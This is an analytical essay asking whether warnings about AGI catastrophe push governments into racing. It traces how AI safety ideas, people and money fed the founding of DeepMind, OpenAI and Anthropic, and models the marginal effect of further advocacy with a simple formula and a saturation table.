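# AI risk advocacy and government attention to AGI: past influence, present influence, and how to estimate the difference

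## The worry that warnings about AGI encourage governments to race

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people at almost everything. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think superintelligence may follow soon after AGI and could be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice (*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

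Some people who expect AGI fear that it could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, perhaps human extinction. For years they have tried to get the public and governments to take the danger seriously. Their warnings may unintentionally encourage governments to race, because they also suggest that AGI could be the most powerful technology anyone has built. An official who hears this may decide that their own country should build it first.

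Whether that worry is a good reason to warn less depends on who draws governments' attention to AGI, and how much. A few terms help distinguish the possible sources of that attention.

AI risk advocacy means efforts by people outside the labs to persuade the public or officials that advanced AI could be catastrophic, through books, open letters, street demonstrations and briefings for legislators. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that it would be dishonest, and likely to backfire, for advocates to hide their fear of extinction and talk about job losses or chatbot-assisted bioterrorism instead. Critics of the movement agree that it has reached legislators. Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, calls a pause in AI development bad policy and worse politics,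 but describes growing demonstrations in favour of one, followed by a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez for a moratorium on building data centres. That sequence alone does not show how much the demonstrations contributed to the bill.

Labs also promote AGI through what can be called a lab AGI narrative, a lab's public account of AGI as near, achievable and very important. Others can give this narrative a military meaning. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes how defence and policy circles, including the think tank RAND, compare AGI to nuclear technology and warn of an arms race between the United States and China. According to the paper, the comparison makes AGI developers look like strategic assets and helps to justify aggressive investment, such as Stargate, a $500 billion infrastructure project that President Trump has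 endorsed.

State attention is the extent to which officials and legislators treat AGI as strategically important in their statements, spending, institutions or laws. A government can show attention in one of these forms without showing it in the others. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, judged that this view was gaining influence in American politics but had not yet changed military or industrial policy much. Two years later Rendall and colleagues find that a race narrative has taken hold in the United States, and quote Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They also point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, which is surprising if it is racing China.

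Governments that take notice of AGI can treat it as a prize to win first (race framing) or as a danger to limit (restraint framing). Advocates usually want governments to adopt the restraint framing. The worry is that advocates will draw officials' attention to AGI, but other people or the officials' own instincts will determine which framing the officials adopt.

### How drawing attention can do harm

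*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable somebody to cause it. A data hazard comes from specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as making a bomb from nuclear fission, which may be all that a capable developer needs. An attention hazard arises when pointing people towards an especially potent idea or piece of data makes harm more likely, even if the information is already public.

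Bostrom argues that public alarm can make a known idea more dangerous by narrowing an adversary's search. There are countless ways of doing harm, most of them poor, and working out which are worth the effort takes time and money. If a country's experts concentrate on defending against viral attacks, they signal that viruses are a more promising weapon than, say, conventional explosives. The better defenders focus on their worst vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an attacker.

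An idea can therefore still do harm after it has been published. Further discussion draws more attention to it, and Bostrom suggests that the amount of "buzz" around an idea is one indication of how much potential it still has.

The definition covers only true information, so if AGI turned out to be an illusion, warnings about its power would fall outside it, though a government might still act on them. A hazard is also only a potential source of harm. Convergence Analysis, a research group, notes that a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology proves safe. Calling AI risk advocacy an attention hazard therefore means claiming that it might do harm, without settling whether it does or how much.

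There are precedents, mostly from biological weapons. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) reports that when Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan inferred that they thought the weapons useful and began its own programme. This is perhaps the most uncomfortable precedent for AGI, because Japan drew that inference from an act of restraint.

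Al-Qaeda's interest in anthrax is better documented, but what prompted it is less clear. Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote to a colleague in April 1999 that the group had become aware of biological weapons only "when the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly worrying aloud about how easy they were to make. Pita and Gunaratna quote the message in *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. They suggest that he may have been referring to the US defense secretary William Cohen, who had held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television in 1997 and said that the same quantity of anthrax could kill half of Washington. Zawahiri's message directly describes an attention hazard, but the former CIA director George Tenet gave a different account, in which the group's interest in weapons of mass destruction followed the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo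 subway by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. That would make the trigger a demonstration rather than a warning, though both may have contributed. Al-Qaeda also made little progress at first. The programme began with a budget of a few thousand dollars, and the microbiologist it recruited failed to obtain a dangerous strain.

How much a warning reveals depends largely on its audience. Lewis and colleagues argue that publicizing an easy-to-find idea gives little to a small number of highly sophisticated bad actors, who probably know it already or will soon rediscover it. A large number of unsophisticated ones, however, might never have found it on their own. The size of an attention hazard is thus the difference between what the audience notices after the warning and what it would have noticed anyway.

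Silence also carries risks. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress discussion often backfire, because an adversary who discovers the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

A weightier example dates from 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a note on the anniversary of his birth, he concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and had classified the results, and he wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to resume its own research. The secrecy alerted Flerov, but it is less clear whether it alerted the state. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's short biography,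 *Georgy Flerov*, leaves open whether Stalin saw the letter. According to the anniversary note, Soviet intelligence had confirmed the Western project by the time the army released Flerov for nuclear work in 1943.

### From weapons to AGI

A supporter of a pause in AI development has applied this kind of reasoning to AGI in a short online post. According to the post, many people who heard the early warnings about powerful AI from Yudkowsky and Bostrom himself concluded that AI was dangerous and that nobody should build it. But a few concluded that AI was powerful and that they should be the ones to build it, which led to the present race between labs. Now that advocates are addressing politicians, the author expects governments to divide in the same way, with some holding back because of the danger and others joining the race to gain the power.

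The author does not think the early warnings did net harm, because they also produced a field of researchers working on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The author is more pessimistic about governments, and believes that most of them have much more power to do harm here than good. But the possible benefit is also large, because a successful campaign might slow the labs by a few years and give alignment researchers time. Overall, the author puts the odds that pause advocacy is net good at about even. This estimate is an informal judgement by someone who wants a pause, but it is still useful as a sign of how uncertain the matter looks to people who share the advocates' aims.

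The argument differs in one respect from Bostrom's main examples, in which the listener is an enemy looking for ways to hurt people. A government that races to AGI may not intend to harm anyone. The concept still covers this case, since Bostrom allows that in competitive situations information can lead to harm that nobody intends. But the mechanism is different, because learning that a technology is dangerous gives a terrorist what they were looking for, while it should discourage a government. The argument therefore needs some reason why a government would take the warning as a sign of AGI's power instead.

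In *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky (2023) describes how warnings could encourage racing. People won't care that building AI hastily could be disastrous for everyone unless they first believe that AI could become extremely powerful within our lifetimes, so an advocate starts with AI's power. But that claim is also easier to understand, and someone may accept it, stop listening, and try to make sure that the right people build AI first. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, calls this attitude the "competition" frame and the alternative the "caution" frame, which correspond to race framing and restraint framing here.

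He is especially worried about national security officials, whose culture he sees as preoccupied with staying ahead of other countries and less interested in dangers that threaten every country. He says he has seen warnings have this effect in several significant cases but declines to name them, so readers cannot check. He disagrees with the view that raising awareness has done more harm than good so far, and he proposes that advocates change their message rather than keep quiet. He wants them to explain how AI could turn on the people who build it, because governments have less reason to race for a machine that threatens its own makers.

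Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing to superintelligence assumes both that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states know this. A state unaware of the advantage would have no motive to race, so anything that draws attention to it could in principle help to start a race. In their analysis, however, the same awareness also gives states a reason to hold back. A rational state that understood the stakes would see the risks of war and of losing control, so it would prefer mutual restraint and race only if it believed that others would. If they are right, a government that doesn't understand the stakes has no reason to race or to sign a treaty.

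Rendall and colleagues find a similar trade-off in officials' disbelief. Policymakers who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction may underestimate the danger of losing control of it, but they are also less likely to start a war to stop a rival from getting it. The paper sees no clear sign that China is currently racing to superintelligence, but warns that it may feel compelled to if the American race narrative takes hold. It traces much of the lobbying behind that narrative to the technology industry, so advocates are at most one of several groups drawing attention to AGI.

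### Two questions that are easy to confuse

The argument in the post about pause advocacy is that warnings about AGI helped to produce the labs, so further warnings may lead governments to race. The claim about the past and the prediction about the future raise separate questions.

The historical question is whether ideas about AI safety, and the people and money that came with them, helped create the AGI ambitions of companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI. Historical dependence is the degree to which these companies' AGI narratives would have been absent, or would have come later, without those ideas, people and money.

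The second question is how much state attention would change if there were somewhat more or less advocacy from now on, now that these labs exist and talk about AGI every day. We can call this present marginal dependence, using "marginal" as economists do, to mean the effect of a small change.

Past and present influence can differ, as they do in a car. The engine needs the starter motor to start but not to keep running, so a passenger who wants to slow down gains nothing by disconnecting it. The accelerator did not start the engine, but pressing it a little harder changes the speed at once. Knowing whether a part helped start the engine therefore does not tell the passenger whether it matters or could do harm now.

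## Judging the historical question: what safety ideas gave the labs

People who say that safety advocates created the AGI labs may mean any of three things. The weakest claim is contact, meaning that a lab's founders knew people who worried about AI, read their work or took their money. A stronger claim is influence, meaning that this contact changed what the founders did or said. The strongest is necessity, meaning that without the safety ideas, people and money, the lab and its account of AGI would have appeared much later or not at all.

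Conference programmes and grant records can show that a lab's founders had contact with safety advocates. Influence is harder to show, because it requires evidence of a choice the founders would probably have made differently without the advocates' ideas, preferably something they wrote at the time. To show that a lab depended on safety advocates, one must show that they were necessary, which even a great deal of contact does not establish. The evidence for necessity can only be indirect, because it concerns a history that never happened. It helps to know whether the founders had other reasons to want AGI, whether other investors would have funded them, and whether anyone outside the safety movement was attempting the same thing.

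### Who knew whom

In 2006 Yudkowsky, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel founded the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on machines that might surpass people. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke there in 2010, when they were looking for money to start DeepMind. Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel, who became an early backer, according to *The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey's biography of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis tells much the same story, according to a review in the Millicosm newsletter.

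In Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, the philosopher Émile Torres puts Thiel's investment at $1.85 million, though accounts of the sum differ. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major funder of AI safety work, invested in DeepMind the following year. Legg had also contributed to SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky set up in 2001.

OpenAI's links are nearly as well documented. Remmelt (2023) notes in *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* that Elon Musk attended a 2015 conference held by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit Tallinn co-founded, before helping to start OpenAI. Open Philanthropy later gave the lab $30 million.

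Anthropic came largely from inside the safety movement. Dario Amodei and six other former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021. Amodei belonged to the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with money and careers and treats AI as a major risk. Jaan Tallinn put in $25 million and led the first funding round of $124 million, Salon reports.

All three labs therefore had contact with safety advocates, but that contact did not always include hearing their warnings. SL4's stated topics included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity", and the Summit covered the promise of AGI as well as the danger, so someone who met Yudkowsky's circle in those years could come away more excited than alarmed.

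### What the founders took from the safety movement

Legg's ambition seems to have come from forecasts of computing progress rather than arguments about danger. He told TIME that he predicted human-level AI by about 2028 after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and that he took the prediction seriously enough to begin a doctorate in 2003. In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had expected computing power and data to grow exponentially for decades, which would reward anyone who found an algorithm that could use them. He expected machines to begin learning from more data than a person encounters in a lifetime in the 2020s.

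Legg also worried about AGI, and in 2011 he called it his "number 1 risk for this century" on LessWrong, the website Yudkowsky had created. He told Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that he had worried about safety well before DeepMind and that the company had always had an AGI safety group. Its first safety hire, around 2013, was willing to work on safety only part-time because he feared for his career. Safety ideas thus affected how DeepMind organized its research and talked about risk, but there is much less reason to think they gave it the goal of building AGI.

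The evidence on OpenAI is better, because Musk's lawsuit against the company made its founders' private correspondence public. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", nine years before the commission reporting to Congress recommended something similar. The next month he wrote that the lab should build "the first general AI", with safety as "a first-class requirement". Both messages appear in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

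The plans for running the lab also covered safety. *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, Field's list of trial exhibits for The Verge, describes Altman's proposal for a Safety Board that would act as a "second key" before the lab released anything dangerous. Musk told Altman that if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term existential threat, "action should follow belief".

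Some of this may have been salesmanship, since Altman wanted money from a man known to fear AI. But he made the same argument in public, writing on his blog in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Few people outside the safety movement were then asking whether anyone could stop AI, and the founders probably wouldn't have asked so early without the movement.

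In January 2016, a safety argument gave OpenAI's founders a reason to publish less, but none of them treated it as a reason to stop building. A correspondent had sent Musk a Slate Star Codex blog post arguing that giving AI away could be dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, conceded part of the argument. He agreed that if AI made a "hard takeoff", a sudden leap to far greater ability, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous build an unsafe system. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal.

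The founders also feared DeepMind. Musk wanted to call the lab "Freemind", in contrast to what he saw as DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach", and he wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". In 2017 Sutskever and Greg Brockman told him that OpenAI existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared his worry that Hassabis might create one, and added that Musk might do so himself. This is closer to Karnofsky's "competition" frame than his "caution" frame, because they feared that the wrong person would control AGI rather than that nobody would.

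Musk combined the two fears when he testified in April 2026. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist,'" he said (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Page co-founded Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk recalled asking what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and said Page replied that this would be fine so long as AI survived. Musk then asked himself what the opposite of Google would be, and settled on an open-source nonprofit.

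Musk gave this account under oath, but he was a plaintiff with an interest in the story, speaking more than ten years after the event. He also told the jury that he had worried about AI since childhood, which, if true, would mean that less of his concern came from safety writers. The verdict is little help in judging his account. The jury sided with OpenAI, whose lawyers argued that Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), and that defence does not depend on why anyone founded the lab.

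Altman credited Yudkowsky more directly on Twitter in 2023, writing that he "got many of us interested in AGI", helped DeepMind get funding and was "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". The Spectator's *The end is nigh* also quotes this remark. Altman added that Yudkowsky might deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it. The remark is consistent with the emails but is weaker evidence, because Altman was teasing a critic who wanted his company shut down.

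Safety ideas may have had their largest effect after the founding, in the decision to build very large language models. According to *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, Amodei's safety researchers wanted a model fluent enough for people to discuss their values with it and correct it. So they joined the team working on GPT, the series of language models that later led to ChatGPT, and trained larger and larger versions. Amodei recognized that larger models could be more dangerous. He argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible but delay release, so that it would have a lead and time to make the models safe. For GPT-3 he wanted to use ten thousand advanced chips at once, at a time when leading university labs considered ten a luxury.

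Other leaders backed him for their own reasons. Sutskever wanted to test his belief in scaling, Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Altman wanted to be as ambitious as possible. Still, in this case a safety argument helped speed up the technology. Anthropic's founding also looks less like a clean break, because the people who left had led much of the scaling. Hao thinks they left over both safety and power.

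### Did the advocates start the race?

In the Salon article, Torres argues that no group has done more to speed up the race to AGI than the people who warn about it, and that without them "there probably wouldn't be an AGI race right now at all".

The best argument for this view is that each lab led to the next. Yudkowsky's introduction helped DeepMind get started, and Google bought it. Musk and Altman then founded OpenAI because they did not trust Google with AGI, and Amodei's group founded Anthropic because they did not trust Altman. If DeepMind had failed to find money in 2010, the later quarrels might never have happened, or might have happened between people with less interest in AGI.

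Hao's reporting also supports the case, as she concludes that even in Silicon Valley no company or investor besides OpenAI invested in scaling without reservation until ChatGPT had appeared. She reports that Google researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, but Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division, could not get the company's leaders to pool its computing power into one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them. DeepMind also underestimated the returns to scale around 2019, according to a second *Book review* of Mallaby's biography, on LessWrong.

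The reply is that the advocates were influential but replaceable. Legg already wanted to build AGI, so he would probably have kept looking for a backer. Thiel invested partly because the idea was contrarian, and he had stopped by late 2012 because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. This suggests that AI was attracting other money within about two years. Legg points out that DeepMind had nothing to do with ImageNet, the image-recognition project that drew much of the early investment into the field. He grants that his company may have "sped things up a bit", but thinks that much of the same work would have happened "before too long anyway", because several groups often reach good ideas at the same time.

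One can say something similar about OpenAI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports Musk's testimony that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI. A company in that position tends to attract challengers. Some readers of the founding emails doubt that the quarrel with Page mattered much, because ambitious people who want to do the most important thing in the world, and think they can do it better than anyone else, would have found some other fault with Google. Without safety ideas, the founders might have pitched the lab to billionaires differently, and perhaps later.

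The people who make this reply often have a stake in it. In his first email to Musk, Altman used the same reasoning, that AGI would "happen anyway", to justify starting a lab. If he was right, OpenAI made little difference to whether AGI arrives. Otherwise, he may have helped make the belief true by acting on it.

The argument from competition also has a gap. Rivalry explains why companies copy a product that sells, but OpenAI was spending heavily on large models before there was much of a product to copy. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China, however good, could have raised a billion dollars without clearly explaining what the technology would be for. At OpenAI, belief in AGI justified the spending, as sales figures would elsewhere. But that belief need not have come from people who feared AGI, since Kurzweil had persuaded Legg with a story of exponential progress.

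In October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release, Altman told OpenAI's board in an email that he wanted to release a small model about as capable as GPT-3 "before Stability or someone else does" (reproduced in Willison, *26 posts tagged “sam-altman”*). The email shows that rivals were catching up by then, but GPT-3 was more than two years old, and they could have been following OpenAI's published work. Altman also hoped that the release would make it harder for new efforts to get funded. An existing lab can delay its competitors as well as inspire them, which makes it even harder to estimate what would have happened without that lab.

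### What the early money bought

Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant is the most visible payment from the safety movement to OpenAI, but it cannot explain why the lab exists, because it came after the founding in December 2015. The grant was large for its time. Fortune (2024) reports that while OpenAI was a nonprofit, Musk gave it under $45 million and its other donors gave over $90 million, so the grant would be somewhat more than a fifth of the total. It is about a quarter of one percent of the $13 billion that Microsoft had invested by 2024.

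The grant also bought a seat on OpenAI's board. Karnofsky told Patel that much of the purpose was to take part in the lab's early decisions. He thought faster progress was bad, other things being equal, because it left less time to prepare. But he guessed that without OpenAI, another company would have been doing similar things with less interest in the risks. He may well be right, but he is not a neutral judge of the grant because he approved it.

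The money brought limited influence. In 2017, when OpenAI's leaders were considering a for-profit structure, Altman reportedly said that Karnofsky was "irked" and might offer more if the lab remained a nonprofit. This second-hand account comes from Field's summary of an email to Musk from his adviser Shivon Zilis. But OpenAI later took billions from Microsoft and became a commercial company.

In the discussion under Remmelt's post, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that staff mattered far more than money. He guesses that people who joined OpenAI for reasons connected with effective altruism brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, though he says most people he talks to would give a smaller figure. He doesn't credit the grant with most of those hires, and still thinks it was probably one of Open Philanthropy's best because it gave the funder influence over safety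 at OpenAI. Nick Laing replied that even a small acceleration might outweigh that benefit.

Early money mattered most at Anthropic. Tallinn provided about a fifth of the first round, and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who funds Open Philanthropy, also invested. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was a prominent effective altruist, later put in $500 million. These investors all preceded Amazon, and it is hard to name others who would have invested so much so early in a group whose main selling point was safety.

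### Imagining a history without the safety movement

In an essay posted online, one writer imagines this other history. Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman, leading scientists never become worried, and nobody founds DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Researchers still invent the transformer, because it helps with machine translation, but nobody calls the technology "general" or talks about making models ever larger. Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese labs sell language models as dull office software. The public notices the models only in 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's actual release, and the models have few safeguards because no one has budgeted for them.

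Then progress catches up abruptly. Chips have kept improving while companies trained fairly small models, so when companies discover that larger models work better, they can scale up with 2027 hardware rather than 2024 hardware. They build far more capable systems and immediately use them internally. Governments have regulated in response to individual accidents, and safety begins to look urgent only after people have handed over much of the economy to AI.

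AI researchers call the unused capacity in this story a hardware overhang. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI, has written that the effect seems real in hindsight. Critics answer that training large models early also raised demand for chips, so a world without early scaling would have fewer chips to scale up with. The essay gets around this objection partly by inventing a deal in which ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-making machines, licenses its technology to other companies. Without that deal, the ending might be much less abrupt.

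The author says that none of this is evidence. The story is useful mainly as a check on another story, no better supported, in which a world without safety advocates gets slower AI and more time to prepare. AI could arrive later and still leave people less prepared, because they would also have started worrying later. But the first story can't test whether the safety movement was necessary for the three labs, because it assumes that they wouldn't exist without it. Even without the movement, Legg could presumably have read Kurzweil.

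### How strong the evidence is

The grades in the table apply to each lab separately. Necessity refers to the lab itself, and the last column gives estimates by Legg and Greenblatt of how much time was at stake.

| Lab | Contact | Influence | Necessity | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Certain | Strong on its safety work, weak on its goal of AGI | Plausible for a start in 2010, weak for a start within a few years | "A bit", for the lab's whole effect on AI progress (Legg) |
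| OpenAI | Certain | Strong | Moderate | Six months to three years, from staff with effective altruist motives (Greenblatt) |
| Anthropic | Certain | Strong | Strong | None offered |

A critic of Anthropic from within the safety movement gives a higher figure for OpenAI, guessing that the lab's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. All of these numbers are informal guesses about how much the labs or their staff sped up the technology, and only part of that effect is due to safety ideas.

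None of them measures historical dependence, meaning how much later companies would have begun to describe AGI as near and important without the safety movement. That delay could be shorter. Legg and his former employer Ben Goertzel were already popularizing the term AGI in the early 2000s, and Legg had made his forecast before DeepMind existed. Anthropic probably would not exist without the safety movement, but two other labs were already promoting AGI when Anthropic began. OpenAI's version of the story, in which AGI is so dangerous that the right people must build it first, depends most on the movement. Without safety advocates, companies would probably still have promised AGI, perhaps a few years later, but with less to say about its dangers.

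## Why the choice about further advocacy turns on the second question

Suppose an advocacy group is deciding whether to brief another hundred legislators next year. Whatever it decides, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic will still exist and will still say that AGI is close. The group can only choose whether to hold the briefings, so it needs to know what difference they would make.

A simple formula helps to show what matters to that comparison:

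A = f(E, L, R)

A is state attention in one country at some later date. E stands for capability events, which are model releases or demonstrations that show officials directly what AI can do. L stands for the labs' AGI narratives, and R for the amount of AI risk advocacy from now on. The function f describes how officials respond to all three. The actions of rival states also draw officials' attention, but a hundred briefings will hardly change those actions, so the formula has no separate term for them. Baseline attention is the level of A when R is zero.

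L depends partly on past advocacy, which we can call P. It may also depend on R, because labs react to what advocates say about them. If R₁ is the amount of advocacy with the briefings and R₀ the amount without them, the briefings change attention by

ΔA = f(E, L(P, R₁), R₁) − f(E, L(P, R₀), R₀)

P has the same value in both halves, because nobody can change it now. The halves differ only in R and in whatever effect R still has on L. For a small change, the difference is roughly

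ΔA ≈ ΔR × (direct effect of R on A + effect of R on L × effect of L on A)

The part in parentheses is present marginal dependence.

Without a safety movement, DeepMind and OpenAI might have appeared in much the same form, or they might not exist at all. Officials now face the same labs either way. If the briefings would raise the chance that their government takes AGI seriously next year from 60% to 62% in both cases, someone who found out which history was true would learn a lot about who deserves the blame, but would have no new reason to hold or cancel the briefings.

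P can still affect the size of the change, because past advocacy helped bring labs and governments to their current positions, and the same briefing may achieve more from one starting point than from another. But the group can find out where officials and labs stand now without knowing how they got there.

### Why the starting point matters

The chance that a government pays serious attention can't go above 100%, so further advocacy must add less as the chance gets close to that limit. This is saturation. A simple way to represent it is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that statisticians often use for probabilities. Each influence adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, x, which is the natural logarithm of the odds. The curve then converts x back into a probability:

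p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Suppose a year of advocacy adds 0.4 to the log-odds of serious government attention, which multiplies the odds by about 1.5. Even odds become 1.5 to 1, which raises the chance from 50% to about 60%. Odds of 19 to 1 become about 28 to 1, which raises the chance only from 95% to 96.6%.

| Chance at the start | After one push of 0.4 | Gain | After five pushes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
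| 5% | 7.3% | 2.3 points | 28% | 23 points |
| 50% | 59.9% | 9.9 points | 88% | 38 points |
| 95% | 96.6% | 1.6 points | 99.3% | 4.3 points |

The size of the push and the shape of the curve are both assumptions, so the table only illustrates the logic. A single push does little at 95% because there is almost no room left for an increase. It also does little at 5%, where there is plenty of room but one push isn't enough to use it. An advocate who started there and gave up after a year might wrongly conclude that the audience couldn't be reached.

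*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, makes a similar point from experience. It argues that a single half-hour meeting with a minister's chief of staff, who has twenty other priorities, is likely to achieve almost nothing. The essay therefore asks funders to stop treating it as waste when several groups take the same message to the same people.

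### Has the ship sailed?

*How Pause AI advocacy could be net harmful*, an online post that gives pause advocacy about even odds of being net good, started an argument about how much attention was left to gain. One commenter thought it was already far too late, because the race between OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic was enough to end the world. The commenter added that governments joining the race might even slow it down by dividing up the talent and the chips. Another commenter said that governments now knew about AI and nothing could change that. The reply was that attention is a matter of degree and governments "could still pay less attention", because so many things compete for officials' time that they might never settle on AI if advocates stopped bringing it up.

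The founder of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, also thought it was too late to stay quiet. He granted that keeping the idea of very powerful AI out of the mainstream would probably be good if people could go back in time. But ChatGPT had by then grown faster than any earlier app, and OpenAI was openly saying that it wanted to build AGI. Another commenter expected advocacy by itself to have relatively little effect, because what individuals said mattered so little compared with ChatGPT.

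The commenters who say that the ship has sailed are right that silence can't bring back the world before ChatGPT, but that doesn't mean attention is near its ceiling. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, suspects that people who worry about AI tend to treat any force above zero as if it were unlimited, for example by dismissing a regulation as worthless because it would miss some dangerous projects. People can make the same mistake about advocacy by assuming that governments that have noticed AGI have little more attention to give, or that advocates who have some effect on governments must have a large one.

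Some evidence suggests that attention still had room to grow in 2026. According to the CeSIA essay, 40 members of the US Congress, about 7% of the total, had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control by the middle of the year. Others may have taken an interest without saying so publicly, but attention in Congress was probably not saturated.

A change in the starting point can also reverse someone's advice without changing their view of the past. *We might get lucky with AGI warning shots. Let's be ready* describes such a reversal. Before ChatGPT, its author was slightly against talking to governments, for fear that they would invest in AGI and bring it closer. After ChatGPT set off a race anyway, the author came to see such talks as one of the best ways to avert a catastrophe. The earlier caution may well have been right at the time, but once E and L had risen so much, a warning could reveal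 less than before.

### Where the history still counts

Some critics predict the effects of future advocacy directly from those of past advocacy. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) makes much the same argument as the post about pause advocacy, but with less doubt. He asks whether raising awareness will have different results with legislators than it had with technology entrepreneurs, and answers, "Of course not."

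In the formula's terms, he is using P as evidence about f, which is legitimate. If talks and introductions helped to produce some of the world's leading AI companies, we shouldn't assume that ideas about AGI have no effect on powerful listeners. But the way founders responded is a poor guide to how legislators will respond. Yudkowsky's circle talked to people who were looking for ideas about AGI when few others discussed it, and an enthusiast with one rich backer could act on what he heard. A legislator today also hears about AGI from the labs and the news, and can't start a programme without colleagues and a budget. Even the record on the labs is mixed, since safety ideas did more to shape OpenAI than to give DeepMind its goal.

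There isn't much history of lobbying governments to learn from either. In the LessWrong discussion of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, one reader says that people in the safety movement mostly avoided governments until two or three years earlier because they worried about military uses of AI.

Landau-Taylor has another argument that doesn't depend on the labs. He says that whenever someone has convinced the US government in the past hundred years that a powerful new technology is important, the government has driven research and development for military purposes. If he is right, there would be reason for caution even if no advocate had ever met Hassabis or Altman. But the government would presumably react the same way if a lab's chief executive or an impressive demonstration convinced it, so the pattern raises the danger of a race with or without further advocacy.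 The pattern may also have exceptions. Grace lists biological weapons among technologies that people seem to have held back out of concern about safety or ethics, though she adds that such weapons may just not be useful.

Landau-Taylor did anticipate that warnings about AI could backfire. In 2013 he asked two leaders of the movement whether raising awareness might inspire people to speed up AI research, and both agreed that it might. But he was wrong about how it would happen. He admits that he was imagining safety researchers in a race against foreign projects, whereas the actual race grew out of competition between American companies.

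The history also matters if advocates still influence the labs. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, describes in *What just happened?* (2026) how researchers who wanted to make AI safe kept making it more capable. At OpenAI, they helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. A researcher described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". Geoffrey Irving, who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, helped start work on DeepMind's first large language model and then led development of a chatbot that was important for Gemini. Ngo thinks that scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise work that people can't easily check, may be the next safety project to remove an obstacle to more capable AI.

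If advocacy still sends people and ideas to the labs, R affects L and also E, since better models produce more capability events. A campaign that makes a young computer scientist worry about AGI may supply a lab with a researcher, whatever its effect on legislators. Each recruit may matter less than before, because safety researchers are no longer a large share of the people who take AGI seriously. But people who can work out for themselves where AI is heading may still be scarce, and a few of them could set a lab's next direction. Either way, these effects belong in the estimate because they are still going on, and the history is useful mainly as a warning to look for them.

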